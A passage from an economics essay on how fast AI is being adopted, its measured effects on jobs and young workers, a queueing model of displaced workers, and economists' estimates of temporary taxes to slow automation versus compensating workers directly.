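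Demirer and colleagues tracked four large app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. This may be because the apps are poor or because people need time to find them, but the data can't show which.

The study may understate the gains. It leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry, and it counts each release once, even if one contains ten times as much new code as another. On the other hand, developers may adopt a new tool just when a big project begins, which could make the gains look larger than they are, although coding tools without AI showed no such pattern in the same tests. The finding that gains shrink on the way to the user seems solid. They may shrink less in the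 future, because the shrinkage depends on people reviewing the code, and AI models are getting better at that.

### Jobs

Most firms say AI has not changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had made no difference to their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment, and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

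The Budget Lab at Yale University used national statistics to measure how fast the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with the pace of change when computers and the internet arrived, according to CFO Brew's *AI's changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025). Its researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the labor market was broadly stable after 33 months. In a 2026 update, the lab again found that AI had only a modest effect, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

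This kind of measure is slow to reflect a change in hiring. If banks stop recruiting graduates as analysts but keep the analysts they have, the share of analysts in the workforce barely moves for years. It therefore makes sense to look for early damage among young workers, where the evidence is more worrying.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. A November 2025 revision put the fall at 16 percent. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such relative decline. The paper compares occupations within the same firm, so a bad year for a particular company can't explain the result, which also held when technology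 firms were left out.

The main reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in young people's employment is timing. The fall began soon after ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any firms used AI for anything important. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Entry-level office jobs may be especially sensitive to both, which would produce much of the same pattern, though this explains the early part of the fall better than its continuation.

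Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached the opposite result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, which makes this stronger evidence than a survey of opinions. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3 percent of their time, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The study only covers the period up to 2024, before firms had agents that could complete long tasks alone. It is also better evidence about people who already had jobs than about graduates whom nobody hired.

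A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US also focuses on missing hires. Its main finding, as reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from a lack of hiring, not layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

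The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million is an estimate that assumes white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020. The decline began in April 2023, and AI can't have caused much of it in the first year, because fewer than one firm in twenty was using AI then. But the absence of layoffs isn't reassuring, because employers that expect AI to do more of the work often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

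Even if AI caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, that would be about 0.3 percent of American employment a year over the three and a half years since April 2023. Even the slow path among Levy Yeyati's scenarios is faster, with displacement starting at about 0.9 percent of the workforce a year and peaking at 2.6 percent. The change is still small for the country as a whole, though it is already large for people looking for a first office job.

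### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected this kind of delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI may change society as much as electricity did, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which has its own limits. A hospital can't let a system make decisions until somebody has shown that it works there, and mistakes in such settings can do too much harm for trial and error to be quick. Other organizations have to rearrange their work around the technology, as factory owners did with electric motors. Even a sudden improvement in AI's abilities would therefore affect society gradually.

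In a survey by Bick and colleagues, 17 percent of medical secretaries use AI, compared with the 61 percent researchers would expect from the content of the work alone. Use is also lower than expected in prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes matter in all of this work, and better models would not remove the rules.

Other findings fit the thesis less well. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the expected share, and so do 71 percent of special education teachers. Workers who can decide how to do their jobs don't seem to wait for their employer to reorganize. Bick and colleagues also find that people with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, so use will probably grow even if few new people start. But saving each worker an hour or two doesn't reorganize a firm,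 and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the larger effects to come from reorganization.

In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Because this finding concerns capability progress, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it without changing their forecast for adoption. The estimate is also for well-specified tasks, and most jobs include a good deal of work that is not well specified.

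METR thinks that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI helping with the research, which makes the company a case of AI adoption. An AI company has staff who know the tools, few outside rules on how it uses them, and strong reasons to reorganize its work. AI seems to have changed Anthropic's pace of output within a few years. A hospital or a bank generally lacks these advantages, so Anthropic is a poor guide to how soon AI will change their work. Its experience does suggest that the delay elsewhere comes more from institutions than from the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But faster progress in AI could weaken their case if models learn to do the reviewing and checking that now limit the gains.

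Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scores forecasts made over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, were among those who most underestimated AI. Experts in AI did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Some of these forecasts concern only capability, which can improve without firms changing anything. Todd himself had predicted that models would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

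The revenue forecasts are relevant to adoption because revenue comes from paying customers. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. This is evidence against the idea that customers are holding back, but revenue can also grow this fast when a small group of customers buys far more. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. The Census count includes a software company as only one firm, however much it spends on agents.

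## Why the same job losses cost more when they come faster

Levy Yeyati's November paper models what a country would lose by moving from a slow path of AI adoption to a fast one, which cuts the 10-to-90 time from 14.6 years to 4.4. American workers have so far taken up AI at roughly the pace of the slow path. Both paths end with 35 percent of labor tasks automated, so any difference in outcomes comes from speed. In his main example, moving to the fast path raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good from 8 to 26 percent.

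### How the queue forms

The adoption curve determines how many workers lose their jobs each year:

$$\Phi(t) = \bar{\imath}\,\kappa\,a(t)\,[1-a(t)]$$

Φ (phi) is the yearly flow of displaced workers as a share of the workforce, and ī is the share of labor tasks that machines eventually take over. As in the logistic curve, κ is the speed of adoption and *a*(*t*) is the level of adoption in year *t*. Tasks are measured in units of one worker's labor, so each unit automated displaces one worker. On the slow path, the flow peaks after 7.3 years at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year; on the fast path, it peaks after 2.2 years at 8.75 percent.

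Displaced workers then search for new work or retrain for it. The number who succeed each year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho_0 U/Z}\right)$$

*U* is the queue of displaced workers who are still searching or retraining. *Z* is adjustment capacity, in workers per year. ρ₀ (rho) is the yearly rate at which a worker leaves the queue when it isn't crowded. Levy Yeyati puts it at 1.26, an average wait of about nine and a half months. While the queue is short, nearly everyone leaves at this rate. As the queue grows, *M* approaches *Z* but can't exceed it.

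Suppose the queue holds one year's capacity. The formula then gives 0.72 *Z* completions a year and an average wait of about 1.4 years. If the queue is four times as long, completions rise only to 0.99 *Z* a year, and the average wait to four years.

In the main example, capacity equals the peak displacement of the slow path, 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 170.7 million people in the American labor force in October, so this would be about 4.5 million people a year. On the fast path, displacement exceeds capacity for the first 4.6 years. In that time 28.6 percent of the workforce lose their jobs, and the economy can place at most 12.1 percent in new ones. At least 16.5 percent, or 28 million Americans, must then be waiting for work or have given up.

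Displaced workers also queue on the slow path, because some crowding begins well before the economy reaches its limit. When displacement peaks, about 3.4 percent of the workforce are waiting, and each of them leaves the queue at half the rate they would without crowding.

### Lower wages and giving up

Workers who get through the queue take jobs in the rest of the economy, and their arrival pushes wages down there:

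$$w = \left[\frac{1-\bar{\imath}}{1-\bar{\imath}+R}\right]^{1/\sigma}$$

The wage *w* starts at 1, *R* is the share of the workforce that has already moved in, and σ (sigma), which he sets at 1.5, measures how easily employers there absorb extra workers. On the fast path, newcomers arrive closer together, so wages fall sooner. Much later, wages are higher on the fast path than on the slow one, because more people have given up and fewer compete for the jobs. By this formula, wages end about 22 percent below their starting level on the slow path and about 18 percent below it on the fast one. The fast transition would therefore look better if judged only by the wages of people in work.

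Wages fall this far partly because the model leaves out an offsetting effect. Automation makes the whole economy richer, which should raise demand for workers in other jobs. In the February version, Levy Yeyati derived a term for this effect and then dropped it, noting that the omission overstates the fall in wages and the number of people who give up. The November model also leaves it out.

A worker in the queue can leave the labor force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring early. Let *V* be the value of staying in the queue, which is the future earnings a worker can expect after allowing for the wait, as a fraction of a benchmark of 13.4 years of average earnings. The yearly rate at which workers leave is

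$$\mu = \frac{\chi}{1+e^{\lambda V-\gamma}}$$

where χ (chi) is how often a chance to leave comes up, about 0.29 times a year, and λ and γ determine how strongly workers respond to *V*. A longer queue and lower wages both reduce *V*, so more of those who get the chance take it. The response is steep. With the values in the main example, a fall in *V* from 0.78 to 0.72 raises the exit rate from about 3 percent a year to about 23 percent.

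On the slow path, 8 percent of displaced workers eventually leave the labor force for good, or 4.3 million people in a labor force the size of America's. On the fast path, 26 percent do, or 14 million. With half the capacity, the shares rise to 24 percent on the slow path and 45 percent on the fast one.

### When a fast transition pays

These losses have to be set against getting the benefits of automation sooner. On average, the fast path delivers the full rise in productivity about six years earlier. For the fast path to pay, that rise must reach the break-even gain, which Levy Yeyati calculates as

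$$g = \frac{(1-\xi)\,\Delta C_D + \Delta C_U}{\Delta B}$$

Δ*C*_D is the extra loss of earnings from people who leave the labor force, and Δ*C*_U is the extra loss from time spent in the queue. Δ*B* is the value of getting each unit of productivity gain sooner, with future amounts discounted at 4 percent a year. ξ (xi) is the value of time out of work, as a fraction of the earnings a person gives up.

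If free time is given no value (ξ = 0), the formula gives the break-even gain in market output, 12.0 percent. About 8.1 points of this come from people who leave and 3.8 from time in the queue. To measure welfare, he sets ξ at 0.58, a figure from an experiment in which Mas and Pallais (2019) offered job applicants random combinations of wages and hours. This reduces the loss from leaving to about 3.4 points and the break-even gain to 7.2 percent. He doesn't apply ξ to time in the queue, since people there are busy searching or training.

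He compares these figures with three outside estimates of the gain from AI. The lowest, 1.4 percent, is the share of working hours that American workers said generative AI saved them in late 2024. The other two, 4.1 and 9.4 percent, are based on *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that forecasts that AI will add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. He compounds those rates over ten years. At the capacity in the main example, only the 9.4 percent estimate exceeds the figure for welfare, and none exceeds the figure for market output.

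The lowest and highest estimates are now out of date. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the hours saved at 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which is still far too little. A newer OECD study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the United States. The upper estimate compounds to 13.8 percent over ten years, which exceeds both thresholds. For Japan and Italy, the upper estimate is 0.8 points a year, which compounds to 8.3 percent and exceeds only the welfare threshold.

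None of these estimates is quite comparable to the break-even gain, which is the whole rise in productivity from now until adoption is complete, minus the cost of the technology and of reorganizing firms. The OECD estimates stop after ten years, when even in the fast scenario only about 60 percent of American firms use AI intensively, so the eventual gain could be larger. But the estimates may also leave out some of the costs.

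A bigger problem is that these estimates don't assume AI takes over 35 percent of labor tasks, and it should raise productivity more as it takes over more work. In the model, wages make up 60 percent of output, so the 7.2 percent gain in output that the fast path needs to break even on welfare equals 12 percent of all wages. The tasks still to be automated account for 31.5 percent of wages, so AI would have to do them for about 38 percent less than the workers cost, if displaced workers are as productive in their new jobs as in their old ones. To break even on market output, AI would have to be 63 percent cheaper. By the same arithmetic, a gain of 1.4 percent would mean that firms replaced nearly a third of the workforce to save 7 percent on those tasks.

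So whether the fast path is justified depends heavily on how much AI costs compared with the workers it replaces. If AI did the tasks for a tenth of what the workers cost, the gain would be about 17 percent, enough to justify the fast path at any capacity that Levy Yeyati considers. If AI saved only a quarter of the cost, the fast path would fail both tests in the main example.

### Why firms automate too early

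If a firm automates one more job when displacement peaks on the slow path, the worker's own transition costs 1.22 years of average earnings in present value. But this worker also joins the queue and slows it down for everyone else. At that point, about 60 percent of a newcomer's chance of getting through comes at the expense of others, so some of them wait longer and some give up. The cost to them, which economists call an externality, is another 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $95,000 at the average pay in Levy Yeyati's data.

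If the firm waited five years, the cost to others would fall from 1.29 to 0.46 years of earnings. Discounting explains a little over a quarter of the fall, and less crowding explains the rest. With the worker's own loss included, the total saving from waiting is also 1.29 years of earnings, by coincidence. If automating the job now is worth one year of earnings more to the firm than automating it in five years, the firm will automate now, although waiting would be better overall.

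Making the firm compensate its own worker wouldn't solve this, because waiting would reduce her loss by only 0.46 years of earnings and automating now would still be profitable. The firm would also have to pay for the delay it causes other people, which is one argument for a tax that slows automation. The problem arises even without carelessness or greed, because places in new work are scarce and a firm pays nothing for using one up.

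There is some evidence that job seekers get in each other's way like this. Levy Yeyati cites a randomized experiment by Crépon and colleagues (2013), in which some of the jobs gained by people who received help would otherwise have gone to job seekers who received none. That experiment involved competition for jobs, and it is still an assumption that job seekers also slow each other's retraining.

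Levy Yeyati also assumes that a firm's profit from automating early equals the benefit to society. If other firms learn from the early adopters for free, the benefit to society is larger, which could offset some of the harm from crowding. In February he concluded that markets always adopt faster than the best pace. In the November version he only identifies jobs that firms would automate too early at the peak, and leaves open the best overall pace.

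### When capacity is very scarce

One would expect speed to do the most damage where capacity is lowest. But the break-even gain rises as capacity shrinks and then falls again:

| Adjustment capacity (share of workforce a year) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
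| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The break-even gain measures only the extra cost of going faster. When the capacity to take in workers is very low, many give up even on the slow path, so going faster drives out fewer additional people. In the village whose owner wants the land for sheep, if the cloth town took in nobody, all forty families would be left without a place at either speed.

Low capacity is still harmful, because both transitions go badly and the slow one is nearly as bad as the fast one. But this complicates the advice Levy Yeyati gave in February, to build up retraining and then let adoption speed up. Doubling capacity from 2.63 to 5.25 percent more than halves the break-even gain for welfare, but doubling it from 0.66 to 1.31 percent raises that gain from 8.1 to 9.0 percent. A country that starts with very little capacity and improves it modestly could therefore have more reason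 to go slowly than before, because a slower pace would now save more workers.

### How much is measured

Levy Yeyati says that nobody has measured adjustment capacity. He set capacity in the main example to match peak displacement on the slow path, and he assumed the shape of the throughput formula. Replacing the formula with another curve that levels off raises the break-even gain for welfare only from 7.2 to 7.4 percent, but this is a weak test because both curves have a ceiling, and the ceiling causes the damage. Letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year lowers the break-even gain to 6.5 percent.

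The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million US workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, of whom 67.6 percent had jobs in January 2026. That is about 1.7 million people placed per year, compared with 4.5 million at full capacity in the main example. The real limit could be much higher, because there was no need to place more. It could also be lower, because many of these people probably found work similar to their old jobs, and workers displaced by AI may not be able to.

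Formal retraining contributes very little of this. In the year to mid-2025, the main federal program trained 37,119 dislocated workers, about one in 4,600 people in the labor force. Studies disagree about how well such programs work. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomized American studies and finds that offering people training raises their employment rate by only two to three percentage points, at a cost of about $13,000. Most people who found work after training would therefore have found it anyway. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million records from the federal program and found that it rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation.

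*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) reports more hopeful results from comparing trainees with similar workers who got only help with their job search. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, the benefit of training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–24. Workers weren't randomly assigned to training, so the trainees may have been more determined to begin with. The results also don't show how quickly a government could provide training to millions of people. Equitable Growth (2026) notes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program for workers who lost jobs to imports, never reached many of the people it was meant for.

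The exit rates rest only partly on firmer data. The 8 percent on the slow path comes from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced workers, and Levy Yeyati chose λ and γ to reproduce it, so only the 26 percent is a result of the model. He doesn't know how crowded the job market was when people in the survey gave up. If it was twice as crowded as he assumes, the break-even gain drops from 12.0 to 8.4 percent for market output and rises slightly, to 7.9 percent, for welfare.

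He bases the workers' response to a longer queue on evidence about unemployment benefits. Ten more weeks of benefits lowered the chance of leaving the labor force in a given month by about half a percentage point, and he assumes that a quarter of these departures would have been permanent. By his formula, those ten weeks raise the value of staying by only 0.6 percent of the benchmark. A fall in *V* from 0.78 to 0.72 is ten times as large. The steep rise in exits over that range comes from the shape of the curve and has not been tested against data.

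Two other inputs affect the final figure more. If automation eventually takes over 25 percent of tasks instead of 35, the break-even gain for welfare falls from 7.2 to 3.8 percent, and at 45 percent of tasks it rises to 9.9. At 25 percent, displacement on the fast path peaks at 6.25 percent of the workforce a year, which still exceeds capacity, but by less, and the queue is shorter. The value of time out of work matters almost as much. If free time is worth only 30 percent of lost earnings to people who have given up looking for work, the break-even gain is 9.5 percent, and if it is worth 72 percent, the gain is 6.1. Mas and Pallais studied job applicants, and people who have given up looking may enjoy their free time much less.

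### New jobs, and who loses the old ones

The most important omission from the November model is the new jobs that automation has often created. In February Levy Yeyati added an extension in which new kinds of work spread along their own S-shaped curve. In this version, the faster these jobs appear, the less wages fall, the fewer people give up, and the faster a country can safely adopt AI. But even if there were enough new jobs to keep wages from falling at all, displaced workers would still have to queue for retraining, and some would leave while they waited.

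In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that 11 million workers will have to change occupation, or between 6 and 16 million depending partly on the pace of adoption. Even 16 million over ten years is less than 1 percent of the labor force a year. In the model, by contrast, 54 million Americans lose their jobs, most of them within five years on the fast path. If the McKinsey estimates are anywhere near right, there will be little of the crowding that drives the model's result. But only about one in seven of the workers McKinsey estimates will have to change occupation could do so with little or no retraining.

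Firms can also keep people out of the queue by retraining them for other jobs in the same company. Levy Yeyati discusses this in his February version but doesn't include it in the calculations. To lower peak displacement on the fast path to the slow path's level, firms would have to find new roles for 70 percent of the workers whose jobs they automate.

A single queue also can't represent differences among displaced workers. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative staff, combine high exposure with little ability to adapt. Crowding might therefore be mild for most workers and severe for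 this smaller group.

In the 2024 survey, 18 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 4 percent of those under 35. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, models older workers as more likely to give up and less likely to complete retraining. In that model, an aging workforce increases the losses from a fast transition even if capacity stays the same. The November model uses one average worker, who doesn't age while waiting. Leaving out aging overstates the loss when someone gives up after a long wait, because a real worker would have fewer earning years left by then.

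A slow transition has another advantage that the model leaves out. Adão and colleagues found that when computers spread, older workers had trouble moving into the new occupations, and younger generations gradually filled them instead. Over fifteen years, many people in a shrinking occupation retire without needing retraining, and new workers choose other occupations from the start. Over four or five years, most of the people in that occupation are still there when their jobs disappear.

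## Whether governments should slow a technology to protect workers

Gradualism means deliberately spreading a change over more time without altering the end result. Four groups of economists have calculated how much governments should slow automation. They estimate that the best tax on the new machines would start at between 1 and 16 percent, and three of the four groups find that it should eventually fall to zero. All four agree that paying displaced workers directly would be better, if a government could identify them and pay them in time.

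### Workers who cannot borrow

Workers who lose their jobs to a machine usually earn much less for a while and then partly recover. They would like to borrow against their later pay, but lenders are wary of people without a job. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that this difficulty in borrowing makes firms automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

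In one model, machines can take over one group of occupations but not another. As machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them and wages in the first group fall. Workers there occasionally get a chance to switch to the other group. Many who switch spend time unemployed or retraining, and all who switch end up 18 percent less productive than before because some of their skills don't carry over. Workers' losses therefore come early, while the economy's gains build up as people move.

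Firms decide how much to automate by discounting future profits at the market interest rate. They ignore how much more an early loss hurts people who can't borrow. For such a worker, the value today of a dollar in year *t* is

$$D(t) = e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{u'(c_t)}{u'(c_0)}$$

where *c* is yearly spending, ρ (rho) measures impatience, and *u*′ is the benefit of one more dollar, which is smaller for people who already spend more. Beraja and Zorzi set ρ at 4 percent and *u*′ at 1/*c*. Suppose a displaced worker's spending drops to $30,000 and takes five years to get back to $50,000. A dollar in five years is then worth 49 cents to her today. A firm that discounts at the model's interest rate of 2 percent values it at 90 cents. The firm would approve an investment that costs $1.00 now and returns $1.30 in five years. If the dollar came out of her pay, she would be worse off even if she later received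 the whole $1.30.

Slower automation keeps a displaced worker's pay up in the years when she needs it most but lowers output later, so it partly replaces the loan she can't get. In the simplest version of the model, a government can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone by slowing automation and discouraging some people from switching occupations. Discouraging switching keeps wages up for workers already in the occupations those people would have entered. Beraja and Zorzi leave this second policy out of their main calculation because governments find it hard to carry out, and without it some people lose.

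That calculation uses a model matched to the United States from 1980 onward. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its endpoint. The best policy stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 6.5 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent.

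That gain is small and uncertain. In a 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi had estimated it at 4 percent, twenty times as much. The revised paper still supports some slowing, but the estimated benefit clearly depends on details of the model.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI. Beraja and Zorzi point out that language software tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily, which weakens the argument for slowing automation. But they found larger gains when wages in the automated occupations fell faster than in the American data. Automation in their model takes 16 years to reach the halfway point, compared with about seven on Levy Yeyati's slow path.

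### A temporary tax on the new technology

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, start from a more familiar reason for helping displaced workers, which is that a dollar does more good for someone whose income has just fallen. In their model a new technology can do certain jobs at a cost that declines over time. Wages in those jobs decline with it, because no employer will pay a worker more than the machine costs. A tax on the machine therefore raises these wages directly. At any moment the best tax rate is

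$$\tau = \sum_x \frac{\ell_x w_x}{m}\left(\frac{\chi_x}{\bar{\chi}} - 1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_x}{\partial \ln k}\right)$$

The sum runs over all groups of jobs *x*. The first factor is the group's total wages (ℓ workers at wage *w*) divided by *m*, total spending on the technology. In the second, χ (chi) is the good an extra dollar does for a worker in the group, and χ̄ is the average for all workers. The third is the percentage by which the group's wages fall when use of the technology, *k*, rises by 1 percent. The tax should be high when many people are still in the affected jobs, when they need money much more than others do, and when limiting use of the technology raises their pay a lot.

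Suppose workers in the affected jobs earn $100 billion in total and firms spend $50 billion on the machines, a ratio of 2. An extra dollar does 20 percent more good for these workers than for the average worker, and 1 percent more machines lowers their wages by 0.2 percent. These workers therefore add 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percent, to the tax on machines. Everyone else adds a little more, because machines raise the wages of people who need the money less. Fifteen years later, enough workers have moved to other jobs to halve total wages in the affected jobs, and spending on machines has doubled. The ratio is now 0.5, so the same calculation gives 2 percent. Once everybody has moved, the tax is zero.

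Some tax on machines is worthwhile at the start because the first few percentage points cost almost nothing. Firms give up only the machines that were barely worth buying, while wages rise for everybody still in the affected jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to two episodes in the United States. The first is the automation of routine work, such as clerical and production jobs. By 2007, the incomes of people who held such jobs in 1985 had grown 16 percent less than those of similar workers elsewhere. The model reproduces a loss that large only if workers leave the affected jobs at just 2.7 percent a year, a rate at which half would still be there after about 26 years if nobody retired. In the model, the best tax is around 10 percent. It starts between 7 and 16 percent, depending on how well households can borrow and share risks, and then declines, reaching 2.5 percent by 2010 in the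 most cautious case. With the tax, workers in the affected jobs gain from automation instead of losing 1 to 3 percent of their welfare. Other workers gain one or two percentage points less than the 8 percent they would have gained without it.

The second episode is competition from Chinese imports after 1991. It affected only 1.6 percent of the workforce, but those workers lost 10 to 12 percent of their welfare. The best tariff would have started at 6 to 15 percent and declined faster. It would have reduced the affected workers' loss by 1 to 3 percentage points, with almost no loss to anyone else.

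If workers can save, the best policy in both episodes is to block the new competition completely for four or five years. This serves as advance notice, since workers can use the time to save and start looking for other work.

The findings above concern the speed of adoption, but Lehr and Restrepo find that slower progress in the technology's capabilities would have made things worse. They calculate that if automation technology had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax in place. A tax discourages the least valuable uses and raises revenue that the government can hand back, while slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. Their slides summarize the advice as "Tax it don't trash it". In a 2018 draft of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning prove more generally that improvements in a technology always raise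 welfare as long as the government can tax its use and sets its taxes well. These results rest on models in which a technology harms people only through their incomes, so they are not evidence against slowing a technology that is dangerous in other ways.

### Why the tax is small and fades

Costinot and Werning (2022) ask what a robot tax can add when the government already taxes income. An income tax treats everyone with the same income alike, whether they are a machinist whose wage has collapsed or a skilled professional who works few hours. A robot tax can help by narrowing the wage gap before the income tax applies. But the income tax already does most of the redistribution, and robots have had only a modest effect on the spread of American wages. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022) gives final estimates of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value for the robot tax and 0.03 to 0.11 percent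 for a tax on trade. The 2018 draft had put the robot tax at 99 percent, so these figures are fragile too.

Costinot and Werning arrive at a lower tax than Lehr and Restrepo, partly because they measure different losses. Costinot and Werning look at how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, while Lehr and Restrepo follow the particular people who held the affected jobs. If a machinist and a nurse swap places in the distribution, its shape stays the same, even though the machinist has lost a great deal. Following particular people seems better for judging the speed of a change, because most of the harm from speed falls on those who already hold the affected jobs when the change comes.

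Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that a government should tax robots only while the older generation is still working. In their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and can't switch later. A robot tax helps older routine workers, but it also draws young people into routine jobs by keeping the pay up. The best rate in the model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the third and zero after that.

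| | Reason for the tax | Starting rate | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5% | Rises to 6.5%, then falls to about zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers need the money more and move slowly | 7–16% | Falls to zero as workers move |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Older workers can't change occupation | 5.1% | Zero after three decades |
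| Costinot and Werning | Income tax can't reach everyone who loses | 1–3.7% | May shrink as robots spread |

Costinot and Werning's tax has no end date because it addresses lasting inequality rather than a transition. The tax may still shrink as robots become more common, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages and there is less to gain from discouraging it.

Guerreiro and colleagues say on the economics site VoxEU that speed justifies intervening this time. Many earlier changes were so slow that older people kept their jobs and only their children had to adapt. That is a good reason to worry about a fast transition, but American occupations were changing unusually slowly in the years before they wrote. The argument applies to AI only if AI displaces people in much less time than a career lasts.

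### Paying the workers instead

The main objection to slowing a technology is that payments could protect workers without giving up some of what the technology could produce, as delay does. All four groups accept this principle. If a government could send money to exactly the people who lost out, an extra dollar would do the same good for everyone, so the second factor in Lehr and Restrepo's formula would be zero, and so would the tax. Beraja and Zorzi's argument would no longer apply either, because workers with enough income would not need to borrow. Beraja and Zorzi add that the problem would not arise if people could insure against the automation of their occupation, but nobody sells such insurance.

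Suppose a clerk earns $60,000 a year and a machine can do her work for $10,000. If the firm installs the machine now, the firm saves $50,000 in the first year, but she loses $30,000 because she needs six months to find another job at the same pay. If the government makes the firm wait a year, she can look for that job while she is still employed, and she loses nothing. The delay costs the firm $50,000 and saves her $30,000. If the firm installed the machine now and paid her $30,000 out of its savings, she would be just as well off and the firm would keep the other $20,000.

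Real payments have overheads. If raising the money and running the program wastes 25 cents for every dollar paid out, compensating the clerk wastes $7,500, still much less than the $20,000 that the delay wastes. But if officials can't tell her apart from other unemployed people, and have to pay three people for each one a machine displaced, the waste rises to $22,500, which is more than the delay wastes.

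The choice therefore depends heavily on how well a government can find the people it means to help. The American record is poor. Trade Adjustment Assistance pays workers only after officials certify that they lost their jobs because of imports, a process Lehr and Restrepo describe as costly, noisy and subjective. They cite an estimate that for each dollar of earnings workers lost to Chinese competition, payments from the program rose by less than one cent, and all government transfers together by about ten cents. Certification also delays payments, and in Beraja and Zorzi's model money helps displaced workers most early in the transition, before their pay has recovered.

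AI would make certification harder. Imports show up in customs records, but a firm that uses AI instead of hiring graduates has dismissed nobody, and none of those graduates could prove that they would have got the job.

General programs such as unemployment insurance don't need to establish that automation hurt a particular worker, but they spread the money over many more people. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a higher marginal income tax rate pays for more generous support. They calculate that a government should respond to automation by raising that rate by only about one percentage point, because most of the extra support would go to people whom automation hadn't hurt and would give them a reason to work less. The existing American safety net makes the best tax on automation lower and shorter-lived, though not zero.

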